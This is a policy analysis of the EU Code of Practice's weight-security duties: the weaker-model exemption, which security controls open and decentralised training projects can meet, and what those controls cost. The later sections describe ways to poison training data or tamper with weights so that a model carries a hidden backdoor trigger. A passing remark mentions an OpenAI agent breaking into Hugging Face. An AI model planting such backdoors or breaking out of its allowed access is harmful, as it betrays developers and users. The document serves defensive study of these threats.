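Suppose somebody has also published a specialised model that scores 75 in virology but only 30 in coding and 35 in mathematics. V is now worse than some public model in each subject, but no single public model beats it in all three. The phrase "at least one model" suggests that V still isn't exempt. The rationale for the exemption suggests that it should be, since a thief could download both public models instead. One argument for the strict wording is that a model that can both plan an experiment and write the software for it may be more useful than two models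 that can each do only one of these tasks, though the difference seems small for most purposes.

### A more careful comparison elsewhere in the Code

The Code contains a much stricter test for a different exemption. A signatory doesn't have to send the AI Office a six-monthly update on one of its leading models if, for each systemic risk, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To meet this test, the signatory needs benchmark scores in each risk area, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It also has to justify the comparison in its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office.

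Commitment 6 doesn't specify benchmarks or a margin, so the Code requires better evidence to skip a progress report than to skip the security commitment. This seems backwards, because a company can still submit a missed report a month later, but if it wrongly considers its model exempt from the security commitment, it may permanently lose control of the weights.

With a safety margin of 10 points, V would stay protected even if the Code allowed comparisons with several public models, because its virology score of 70 is only 5 points below the specialised model's 75.

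The stricter test can't replace the exemption as it stands, because it requires the reference model to be safe. Security depends only on whether the better model is available. If a public model can already help people build weapons, stealing a private one that is slightly worse at it adds little danger, however unsafe both are. Signatories could sensibly borrow the test's measurements and margin, but not its requirement for a safe reference model.

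### A duty that starts during training

Nearly every model is weaker than the best public one early in training, and the most advanced models overtake it later. Suppose Project C, the closed company, trains a model for 100 days, and the model passes the best public one on day 70. If the exemption applies to each set of weights separately, as the security duty probably does, the checkpoints C saves before day 70 are exempt, and those it saves from then on need full protection.

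C can't know exactly when that day comes. If it tests the model every 20 days, it will learn on day 80 that it should have started protecting the weights by day 70. It can forecast the model's general performance from smaller training runs, but particular abilities are harder to predict, and a short period of post-training can raise them quickly. A hacker could also get into C's network on day 30, before there is anything worth stealing, and stay there until there is.

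It is safer to base security on the capabilities a model is likely to reach. METR's template does this by calling for SL3 security "before developing a model that reaches this risk tier". The Code partly supports this approach, since Commitment 6 covers the entire lifecycle, but it exempts any model whose capabilities "are" inferior. Because that wording is in the present tense, a company that wanted to save money could claim the exemption for most of a training run.

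A model can also become exempt again after training, when public models catch up. Casper and colleagues estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, the Code's security duties will probably stop applying to a leading closed model within about a year of its completion, even if its developer publishes nothing.

This changes the earlier comparison between Projects B and C. C's risk was 17 units on the assumption that a theft at any time during its three years of secrecy would do 100 units of harm. If public models overtake C's after one year, and a theft does almost no harm from then on, C's risk falls to about 6 units. That is still more than 30 times the risk from B's two months of testing.

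In practice, C won't drop its security measures after a year, because by then it will be training a stronger model in the same data centre. For companies at the frontier, the exemption mostly determines which older model weights they can stop protecting.

### The developer of the strongest open model

The exemption does not help a developer who is about to publish the world's best open-weight model, because no stronger model is public yet. The duty applies in full until the weights are uploaded.

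Suppose the best public model scores 70 in every risk area. Project B has an unreleased model that scores 75, and a rival has a closed model that scores 72. If both have signed the Code, both must guard their weights. When B uploads its model, B's duty ends, and so does the rival's, because its score of 72 is now inferior to the public model's 75. B has paid for two months of security by then, and its release means the Code no longer requires the rival to pay for its own. If B's model had scored only 68, B would have been exempt throughout.

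The burden seems fair for B, though B could reasonably complain that the Code puts it on whoever contributes most to the public. During the two months of tests, B's model is the one that a thief can't get anywhere else, so securing it then is useful.

The exemption is harder to defend for a project that leads the field while training in public, because it depends on which model is better and not on by how much. Each week's checkpoint is slightly better than the one the project posted the week before, which is the best public model in the world. The new checkpoint is therefore not exempt, although a thief who took it would gain only a few days' training.

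Each strong open release exempts more models from the security duties, and the regulator has no say in it. A company that has never signed the Code, in a country where the AI Office has little influence, can end the security duties of several European signatories with a single release. This is no cause for alarm, because guarding a weaker model protects nothing once a stronger one is public.

A better reason to worry is that the public model may not actually be stronger. Developers like to announce high scores, and a model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers. A signatory that wants to stop paying for security has an incentive to accept a rival's inflated scores. But anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so a signatory that claims the exemption should run the same tests on both models, with the public one fine-tuned not to refuse dangerous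 requests.

### Leaked and withdrawn models as the comparison

A leaked model can probably serve as the comparison. The Code requires only that the weights "are publicly available for download", and thieves can use a leaked model as easily as a published one. The American rule was less clear, because it compared closed models with "published" ones, and it is unclear under export law whether a leak counts as publication.

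Relying on a leaked model to claim the exemption is difficult in practice. To show that its own model is weaker, a signatory might have to download and run another company's stolen model, which its lawyers are unlikely to allow. It could use the scores that the other company announced, but those may describe a better version than the one that leaked. The copy of Mistral's model that leaked in 2024, for example, had less precise weights than the original. A leak that was available only briefly on an obscure forum is also a poor reason to stop protecting a model. A signatory could reasonably rely on a leak once copies are easy to find and independent testers have measured their performance.

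The exemption's present tense also has an odd result when a developer withdraws a model. The developer's duty to secure that model probably doesn't resume, but other companies' exemptions depend on a better model being available now. If the best public model disappeared completely from the internet, companies would have to protect slightly weaker models again. This will rarely matter, since copies of any popular model survive somewhere.

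### Who is exempt in late 2026

If open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind, the exemption covers a large part of the industry but not its leaders. The table gives the likely position of systemic-risk models whose developers have signed the Code.

| Model | Exempt from Commitment 6? |
|---|---|
| Newest closed model from a leading company | No |
| Leading company's closed model from more than a year ago | Probably, if public models have overtaken it in every risk area |
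| Closed model that has always been weaker than the best open ones | Yes |
| Closed model that is mediocre overall but unusually strong in biology | Not on the better reading |
| Next open-weight model to take the lead, before upload | No |
| Any weaker open-weight model, before upload | Yes |

The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong in the first row. Mistral's position is less obvious because it has signed the Code and publishes strong models. It had to guard Large 4 during the three weeks between the preview and the release in October 2026 unless some other downloadable model, perhaps a Chinese one, was better in every risk area. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't signed, so they can't claim the exemption, but they could make the same argument to the Commission about what "adequate" security means under Article 55.

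An estimate in months of the gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to any of these cases. It describes the overall gap, and the gap in biology or hacking may be wider or narrower. It also compares the best models of each kind, while the exemption requires comparing two particular models.

Project A, the nonprofit that posts a checkpoint every week, is almost certainly exempt. Its model has 100 billion parameters and took barely more than 10^25 operations to train, while Large 4, which anyone can download, has a trillion parameters. If A signs the Code, it probably has no duty under Commitment 6 to encrypt its weights or keep a register of devices, even for the few days before each upload. The Code therefore conflicts with open development only when an open project's model is stronger than every other public model, because the project would then have to protect each new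 checkpoint until it posted it.

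## Which security controls a project developed in public can meet

The weaker-model exemption frees most open projects from the security commitment in the EU *Code of Practice*, but it wouldn't cover a project whose model led the field. If that project signed the Code, it would have to meet the 25 security objectives in Appendix 4, which names measures for each. It could use other measures if it showed in its Model Report that they achieve the same objectives.

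Which security controls an open project could meet depends mostly on who holds the weights during training. In some projects a small staff keeps them until training ends, while in others machines belonging to outsiders have a full copy from the first day.

### Checkpoints published after training

EleutherAI began as a grassroots effort to build a public language model and became a well-known open research group. Its 2023 Pythia suite has 16 models with 154 intermediate checkpoints each, according to EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper that five other organisations signed. Every model was trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can find out when in training a behaviour appeared. The largest model has 12 billion parameters, and the paper introducing the suite had 13 authors.

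The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, announced its OLMo project in May 2023. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, lists OLMo among open efforts that include Pythia and BLOOM. Olmo 3 comes in 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes. Wolfe explains in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Ai2 released all of the model's data and code, along with checkpoints from the whole training process, so anyone with enough computing power could retrain it from scratch. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open training software for large models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

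Projects that plan to publish their weights can protect them before release in much the same way as a closed company. For example, Ai2 could keep an unfinished Olmo model in encrypted storage that only six people can open, and still publish every checkpoint afterwards.

### Work that is public as it happens

BigScience was one of the most open projects of its day, but it still held unreleased weights for months while training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in 2022. More than 1,200 researchers took part over a year, in over 30 working groups, and the model was trained on a French public supercomputer. The engineers published their training logs and a diary of crashes and repairs during the run, but BigScience released the weights only in July 2022, after nearly four months of training.

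One current example is Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. The nonprofit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. Marin calls itself an open lab that shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes "in real-time", and it invites anyone to contribute. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept the training going on most days of the project's 32-billion-parameter run in 2025. The full-time staff has since grown to ten, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

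Those ten people have trained a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Pre-training ran on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and ended on November 5, 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). Anyone could follow the run live. Before it started, the team published a forecast of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

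Marin provides training checkpoints as well as final weights, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), but the announcement gives no schedule for posting them. The schedule matters for security. Marin saved a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps in its earlier 8-billion-parameter run. The 535B run took about 390,000 steps of 46.1 million tokens each, so the same interval would give 19 checkpoints before the end, about four days apart. Marin would resemble Project A, the invented nonprofit with weekly uploads, if it posted each checkpoint immediately, or BigScience, with public logs and private weights, if it waited until the end.

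### Training on other people's machines

Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on machines from 30 independent providers, which could join and leave during the run. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines, each with eight chips, worked at once across three continents. Each machine held a full copy of the model. The machines exchanged compressed updates periodically because the internet is too slow to do so after every step.

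Prime Intellect used outside contributors for only part of the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from May 2025. The contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and coding problems for the model to learn from, while a central cluster adjusted the weights. Generating the answers required the current weights, so Prime Intellect kept sending contributors new copies. It later trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips, so not every model in the series used decentralised training.

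Nous Research, another American company, built Psyche, a network that uses a blockchain to coordinate the machines in a training run. In May 2025 it began training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on a planned 20 trillion tokens, and it posted checkpoints during training. Early decentralised runs mostly relied on approved participants, but anyone could join the training run for Covenant-72B, which the Templar project presented in 2026. That model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

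The table estimates each project's training compute with the formula C = 6 × N × D.

| Project | Parameters | Who could get the weights during training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (largest model) | 12 billion | Project members | 2 × 10^22 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | Ai2 and its partners | About 1 × 10^24 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | Project members | 4 × 10^23 |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion in use) | Staff, and the public for any checkpoint already posted | 2.5 × 10^24 |
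| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Every machine in the run | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Every machine in the run, and the public | 4.8 × 10^24 as planned |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone who joined | 5 × 10^23 |

None of them reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Code's security commitment probably doesn't bind them. Marin also trails the best open models; *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts its previous model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the open-weight frontier for its size. But a run four times the size of Marin's would cross the threshold, and its developers would face the requirements listed below.

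### Appendix 4, control by control

The table covers weights that a project hasn't yet posted. The last column assumes that strangers can join and that each machine needs a full copy of the weights.

| Control | Published after training | Published during training | Open decentralised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of every copy | Yes | Until each upload | No |
| Encryption in storage, decryption only in memory | Yes | Until each upload | In part: contributors can save what they decrypt |
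| Protected hardware during use | Yes, on suitable machines | Yes, on suitable machines | In part: few contributors have it |
| Named and limited access | Yes | Yes for changing weights; for reading them, until each upload | Only for approving changes |
| Background checks | Yes | For staff, hardly for volunteers | No |
| Isolation of the running model | Yes | Yes | In part: each contributor has to do it |
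| Checks of training data | Yes | Yes, with outside help | Yes for the official data, but contributors can swap in their own |
| Outside security review | Yes | Yes | For the shared software, not for every machine |

The registry is the control that a project developed in public most clearly cannot meet. Its objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters", and no substitute measure can restore that accountability once strangers hold copies.

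A decentralised project can encrypt its weights so that nobody can read them on their way to contributors. But each contributor's machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its owner can then save the decrypted weights.

Protected hardware, or confidential computing, is supposed to solve that problem by hiding the weights even from the machine's owner. The processor can also send a remote party a signed statement of which program is running, so a project could in principle send weights only to machines that provide one. But many contributors' chips lack the feature, and a machine's owner can attack the hardware physically. In October 2025, academic researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. A decentralised network can't prevent such attacks by restricting physical access,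 as a data centre can, because strangers own the machines.

The table does not cover a proposal from Pluralis Research to split a model so that each participant holds only a slice, with the slices changing over time so that nobody can collect a matching set. If this worked at scale, a decentralised project might keep its weights more secret than a company can, because no single machine would hold enough of the model to be worth stealing. But the project would have to give up publishing checkpoints, which is a large part of why most of these projects exist.

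An open project should make its public checkpoints easy to read, so it needs to limit only who can change the next one. Anybody can suggest a change to Marin's code on GitHub, for example, but it takes effect only when somebody with the right permissions accepts it. The Code calls for the list of people and software with access to unreleased weights to be checked at least every six months and enforced with multifactor login. An open project can apply the same controls to the permission to change those weights.

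People usually hold that permission through ordinary online accounts. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) examines 14 open language model projects and shows them using services such as GitHub, Hugging Face, Discord and Slack. An intruder who takes over a maintainer's GitHub account may not need to break into the training cluster.

Background checks suit a project with ten employees. The Code's measure names only employees and contractors, so on a literal reading it excludes volunteers, though the objective clearly covers anyone trying to get access to the weights through their work. Volunteers are a risk too. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years, become a maintainer, and then planted it. A background check on an invented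 name would have found very little. Requiring a second maintainer to approve every change might have helped more, provided the second maintainer wasn't also a false identity.

Isolation is mostly compatible with open development. The Code calls for "sandboxes around models" to stop a model from copying its own weights out. This serves no purpose for a checkpoint that anyone can download, but the sandbox is still needed to protect other people's computers, as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

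Outside security reviewers can inspect an open project's code without signing anything, and a public bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) suits a project that already works in public. Other parts of the Code's assurance list are harder for a small staff to meet, particularly a security team to watch for alarms. Hall is pleased that the 535B run recovered from hardware failures by itself, so the team never set up a pager system for its on-call rotation. Automatic recovery doesn't replace a security team, though, because an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed doesn't set off the same alarms as a broken chip.

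Marin also rents its machines from the cloud company CoreWeave, which controls physical access to them. A project that rents machines can still meet the Code's objective, but it has to rely on the provider's physical security. The second Fireworks breach in October 2026 began at an outside cloud provider.

Nearly all the measures that a project developed in public cannot meet are meant to stop people from reading or copying weights. It can still meet those that stop people from changing weights, and a project that accepts work from strangers needs these more than a closed company does. Appendix 4 has few measures aimed mainly at tampering. The most direct is "checking training data for indications of tampering", which it lists under insider threats, although an attacker with no access to the project can also poison data.

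The secrecy measures also encourage projects to publish early. The security duty for a checkpoint ends when the public can download it, so the easiest way to comply is to upload it sooner. This is harmless for a project that publishes weekly checkpoints of a modest model, but a frontier project might skip a week of useful tests to end its encryption duties. The Code's separate commitments on assessing risk should prevent that.

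### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning it, which means getting text they chose into its training data. Each poisoned document pairs the backdoor's trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns the pairing as it learns everything else.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that undermined the long-standing assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Under that assumption, large models would be harder to poison, because a fixed share of trillions of tokens is an enormous amount of text.

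The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scaled the training data with model size, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each setup, for a total of 72.

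The attack didn't reliably work with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

Producing gibberish is easy to teach a model and not very dangerous. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might take many more documents. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards. But the number of documents needed barely changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it would be unwise to rely on size for protection.

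Marin's data pipeline started with 18.7 billion documents from 152 open datasets, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). If 250 of those documents were poisoned, defenders would be looking for about one in every 75 million.

The pipeline filters documents to make a better model, and any protection against poisoning is a side effect. It removes 2.33 billion duplicate documents. This would stop an attacker who copied one document 250 times, but the documents in the experiment each had different random text. The pipeline also removes documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark, to keep test answers out of the training data, but a poisoned document doesn't need to contain benchmark text. It then scores documents for quality, which might rank gibberish lower, though an attacker can write poisoned documents that read well.

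The public loss forecast would not reveal the poisoning either, because 420,000 poisoned tokens among 18 trillion are about one in 43 million, much too few to move the loss curve. The forecast is still an excellent check against accidents, since Dial reports that Marin's two previous large runs landed within 1 percent of their predicted loss.

Held notes that most of the data, by volume, comes from a handful of open-source labs. A break-in at one of them could affect Marin and everyone else who uses the same datasets. Casper and colleagues similarly note that open-weight models in general tend to pass through many hands, and that a longer supply chain gives a single bad actor more places to insert a backdoor.

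Attackers can poison some training data without a break-in. Image datasets often contain web addresses instead of pictures. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google and ETH Zurich showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and serve new pictures to anyone who downloaded the dataset later. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets. An inexpensive remedy is for the dataset's creator to publish a fingerprint of each file when collecting it, so that later users can throw out any file that has changed.

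Publishing the training data probably helps defenders more than attackers, provided that somebody actually checks the data for poison. An attacker can study Marin's public list of sources and pick the weakest. But an attacker can also guess that a closed company scrapes the web, and that guess may be enough if a few hundred poisoned documents can compromise a model. Publication also lets outsiders search the data for poison, which only the company's own staff can do when the data is closed.

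Outsiders sometimes find problems in public training data. EleutherAI describes how a reporter investigated Lensa, an app that turned photographs of women into sexualised pictures. The underlying image model had been trained on a public dataset, so the reporter could find specific images that encouraged this behaviour. But the reporter was looking for the cause of a known problem. A hidden trigger is harder to find because nobody knows what to search for.

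Published checkpoints can help trace a backdoor once somebody has noticed it. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. If a bad behaviour is absent at the start of training and present at the end, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the run, and repeat. Eight tests are enough to find the interval in which the behaviour appeared, which typically covers about 0.7 percent of the training data. This works well if an intruder altered a checkpoint or added a bad batch late in training, but less well if poisoned documents were scattered through the whole run. The behaviour then appears when enough of them have accumulated, so most of the documents that caused it come before the interval.

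### Checking a downloaded model

A user who downloads a model can use a cryptographic hash to check that the file is the one the developer posted. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. The user computes the hash of the download and compares it with the developer's.

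That comparison gives no protection if an intruder controls the website that hosts both the file and the developer's hash, since the intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that does this for AI models. A developer can use it with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log, so a small project doesn't have to look after a long-lived key.

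A signature protects users from forged weights only if they check whose signature it is. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an older EleutherAI model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The altered model did almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark, so routine testing would probably not have caught it. A signature check would have caught it only if the user required the real EleutherAI's signature, because a forger can sign altered weights in their own name.

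Users may also read too much into the labels on a download page. Marin's Hugging Face page for an 8-billion-parameter model marks the latest change as "verified" and individual files as "Safe". "Verified" refers to the signature on the change, and "Safe" refers to a scan for malicious code. Neither check tests the weights for a backdoor. Marin does take one worthwhile precaution by publishing the weights in safetensors, a format that holds numbers and can't run a program when someone opens the file.

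Signing a model does not protect against tampering that happened before it was signed. If someone altered the training data in March to plant a backdoor and the developer signed the finished model in June, every copy has the backdoor and a valid signature.

An openly developed project can also let the public check its training, which a closed company can't. If the code, data and checkpoints are all available, an outsider can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the results match. This requires software that gives exactly the same result every time. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) claim in *Levanter* that the training software behind Marin does this, even for runs that stop and resume. If checkpoints divide a run into 20 equal intervals, repeating one takes about a twentieth of the run's computing power. An auditor who picked intervals at random could make tampering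 risky without repeating the whole run.

However, a run can be hard to repeat exactly, because different chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The outsider may therefore need the same hardware. Faults can also look like sabotage. Dial reports that a faulty calculation on Marin's new chips made one value collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in roughly one run out of ten. An auditor who compared an affected run with a clean one would have found a mismatch and might have suspected an intruder.

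Open projects also change their own training runs while they are under way. For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin planned to start, measure closely, and make "evidence-driven changes mid-flight". The data mixture for the 535B run also changed partway through. An auditor can only tell such changes from tampering if the project records who made each one and why. Marin's public documentation of everything is therefore quite a good security control against tampering, although it does nothing for secrecy.

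### Checking work from untrusted machines

A decentralised project has to trust results from computers it doesn't control. A contributor might cheat to save money, for example by running a smaller model and claiming the reward for the large one. Another might want to plant a backdoor. The project could repeat every calculation itself, but it would then need enough computing power to do all the work without the contributors.

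INTELLECT-2 used a check called TOPLOC, which takes less computation. While a contributor's machine generates an answer, it records a compressed fingerprint of some of the model's internal values. A trusted machine feeds the finished answer through the same model and compares the resulting internal values with the fingerprint. Checking is much faster than generating because a model has to produce an answer one token at a time but can read a finished one all at once. The comparison allows small differences so that honest contributors with different chips don't fail.

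In Prime Intellect's tests, TOPLOC detected every substitution of a different model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false positives. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The fingerprint took 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the model's internal values directly.

A correct fingerprint shows that the contributor ran the right model, but not that they submitted the first answer it gave. Someone could generate 50 answers and send in the worst, or cut answers short to save time. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked how answers ended and how likely their tokens were. It assigned problems to each machine so that contributors couldn't choose convenient ones. Machines that failed the checks could lose their place in the run. Contributors also needed protection because they received new weights through relay servers, so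 their machines compared the SHA-256 hash of each download with the official one before using the weights.

Decentralised pre-training is harder to check, because contributors send changes to the weights instead of answers. Psyche's designers proposed giving some of the data to more than one machine and comparing the results. Machines with different chips won't produce exactly the same results even when nobody is cheating, so the comparison has to measure similarity. A patient attacker may be able to make harmful changes small enough to pass.

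In Templar's system, a checking machine applies a contributor's update to the model and measures whether the loss goes down. It also compares the improvement on the data assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other data, which helps expose anyone who skipped the assigned work or copied somebody else's. Covenant-72B finished training with open membership under this kind of scheme. Although some contributors presumably tried to cheat, the model performed competitively with centrally trained models that had used similar amounts of computing power.

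A drop in loss is good evidence against freeloaders but weak evidence against backdoors, because an update can improve the model's text prediction while also teaching it a hidden trigger. In 2018, researchers at Cornell Tech demonstrated this danger in federated learning, an older method in which many devices train one shared model. They showed that a single attacker, chosen for one round of training, could immediately make the shared model perform a hidden task perfectly. Their models were tiny by today's standards, and large runs combine and compress updates in ways that may weaken the attack. But a project that accepts updates from anyone has to assume that someone will try to insert a backdoor.

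INTELLECT-2's division of labour looks like the safer design for a project large enough to fall under the EU rules, because strangers do work that a trusted machine can check with little computation, and only the central cluster changes the weights. Its base model is harder to defend. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba whose training data isn't public. If that data was poisoned, no check on the contributors would find it. *Project Greenhouse* doesn't count DR Tulu, an otherwise open research agent, as fully open because it also began with a model whose training data isn't fully available.

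## What weight security costs and who can pay for it

A project can develop a model in public and still use most of the controls against tampering, as well as many of the controls against copying until it uploads the weights. But it may be unable to afford them. Nobody seems to have published the full cost of securing a model at any of RAND's five levels, though figures exist for parts of that cost.

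### Security staff

The most useful staffing figure comes from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company expected its ASL-3 security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or closely related tasks. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not governments that specifically target the company. Signatories to the EU Code must plan for much the same attackers.

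That share is 200 to 400 people at a company with 4,000 employees but only half a person to one person at a lab with ten, and the work doesn't shrink in proportion. The security team that the Code calls for would need more than four full-time people to watch for alarms through all 168 hours of the week, even if nobody took time off. A small lab has to buy monitoring from an outside firm or go without it at night.

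### Protected hardware

Researchers have carefully measured the cost of only one part of weight security, confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processors. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips to run the same jobs with and without this protection.

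Calculations inside a chip ran at almost full speed. The delay came from encrypting data sent between chips, which have to combine their results at every training step. For a model with 41 billion parameters, each step took 13 percent longer (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95). The slowdown was 11 percent for a model that used only some of its parameters for each token, and 24 percent for the 41-billion-parameter model with a less precise number format.

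The slowdown was much smaller for running a finished model, about 1 to 3 percent, but only with well-tuned software. With standard software, it was 30 to 40 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of about 21 to 30 percent on an older chip, depending on the model. A project with nobody to tune the software may therefore face ten times the slowdown for the same protection.

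These results come from single machines, whereas a large training run needs dozens or hundreds. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, but they explain why it would slow down. Protected mode blocks the direct route between a chip and the network, so the data has to go through an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second, while network cards in large clusters often carry 50. The slowdown for a large run could be far above 13 percent, but no public figure exists. A new hardware standard should eventually allow the direct route in protected mode.

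### Facilities and the higher security levels

A small project usually rents its machines, so its rent already covers the data centre's locks and guards. There is no public estimate of how much more a building suitable for SL3 or SL4 costs than an ordinary data centre.

One rough estimate exists of the cost of SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weight security, says full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding" and that the US government should lead their construction. Nevo wrote in 2025 that the country was still years away from being able to protect AI systems at that level.

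The lower levels mostly require organisations to buy and apply things that already exist, while the highest, SL5, depends on new technology and buildings. SecurityWeek reported RAND's 2024 warning that some measures could take five years, including hardware that can process weights while keeping them encrypted. Nvidia's current chips do part of this, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial chips' threat models exclude physical attacks. Their draft standard aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and starts with facilities and hardware because companies must plan those years ahead.

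A decentralised project could not reach SL5 under that draft, whatever its budget. Each system with direct access to the weights must be inside a single building, and any large transfer between buildings must be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule.

### Outside testing and slower research

Anthropic's policy requires independent checks, audits and penetration tests by well-known experts for ASL-3, but gives no prices. Security firms usually price each job separately, and testing one cloud account costs far less than testing a whole company.

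Weight security may hurt a frontier company most by slowing its research, but nobody has quantified this effect. In *Security*, the speaker warned that dividing information as strictly as American intelligence agencies do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". The speaker also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside their data centres.

A smaller drawback of protected mode is that it deliberately disables the tools that show engineers in detail what a chip is doing, because precise timings can leak secrets. Engineers use those tools to find out why a run is slow, so protected mode makes training harder to speed up as well as slower.

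### A worked budget

The budget below compares a university-scale project with Project A, the nonprofit that trains in public and posts a checkpoint every week. The university project uses 10^24 operations, about as many as Olmo 3, and Project A uses 1.02 × 10^25. The university project is far below the EU threshold, so its column shows what the Code's measures would cost if it adopted them voluntarily.

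The assumptions are:

- Each project has ten staff and trains for six months. The budget covers a year, including six months of preparation.
- An Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2.35 an hour. That was the price on one-year contracts in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.
- A security engineer costs $200,000 a year, including overheads.
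- Basic measures take half an engineer's time and $10,000 of equipment. They cover strong logins, encrypted storage, access logs, prompt software updates and signed releases.
- The Code's full list takes two engineers ($400,000), an outside monitoring service ($150,000), a security review with a break-in test ($150,000), and background checks, training, bug bounties and software ($100,000).
- Confidential computing makes training 13 percent longer.
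- The rent for the chips covers physical security.

The salaries and service prices are guesses, and the 13 percent comes from a newer chip than the H100. Training cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price:

T = operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2.35

This gives about 694,000 chip-hours and $1.63 million for the university project, and 7.08 million chip-hours and $16.65 million for Project A.

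| | University project | Project A |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1.63 million | $16.65 million |
| Basic measures | $0.11 million (7% of training cost) | $0.11 million (0.7%) |
| Full list: staff, services and testing | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |
| Full list: slower training | $0.21 million | $2.16 million |
| Full list: total | $1.01 million (62%) | $2.96 million (18%) |

Staff, monitoring and testing cost the same for both projects, while the slowdown grows with the run. If F is the fixed cost and s is the slowdown, security costs this share of the training budget:

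F/T + s

For the university project, that is 49 percent plus 13 percent. For Project A, it is 5 percent plus 13 percent. A tenfold increase in the size of the run makes the fixed part almost negligible but does nothing to the slowdown. (A larger organisation would need more security staff, so F isn't truly fixed.)

The university's share looks so high partly because the table counts only the final run. Ten salaries at the same rate would add $2 million, and the full list would then cost 28 percent of the combined total. Many universities also have a security office that already handles logins, updates and monitoring, which could remove much of the $800,000.

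Chip prices also matter, because security takes a larger share of the budget when computing is cheap. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), as updated in October 2026, gives Amazon's list price for reserved blocks of chips as $5.97 per H100-hour. At that price the university's run costs $4.15 million, and the full list costs 32 percent of that.

The slowdown is the most uncertain figure. The university project needs about 160 chips, or 20 machines of the kind Asad and Grunseid tested, and Project A needs about 200 machines. If traffic between machines raised the slowdown to 50 percent, it would cost Project A $8.3 million instead of $2.2 million.

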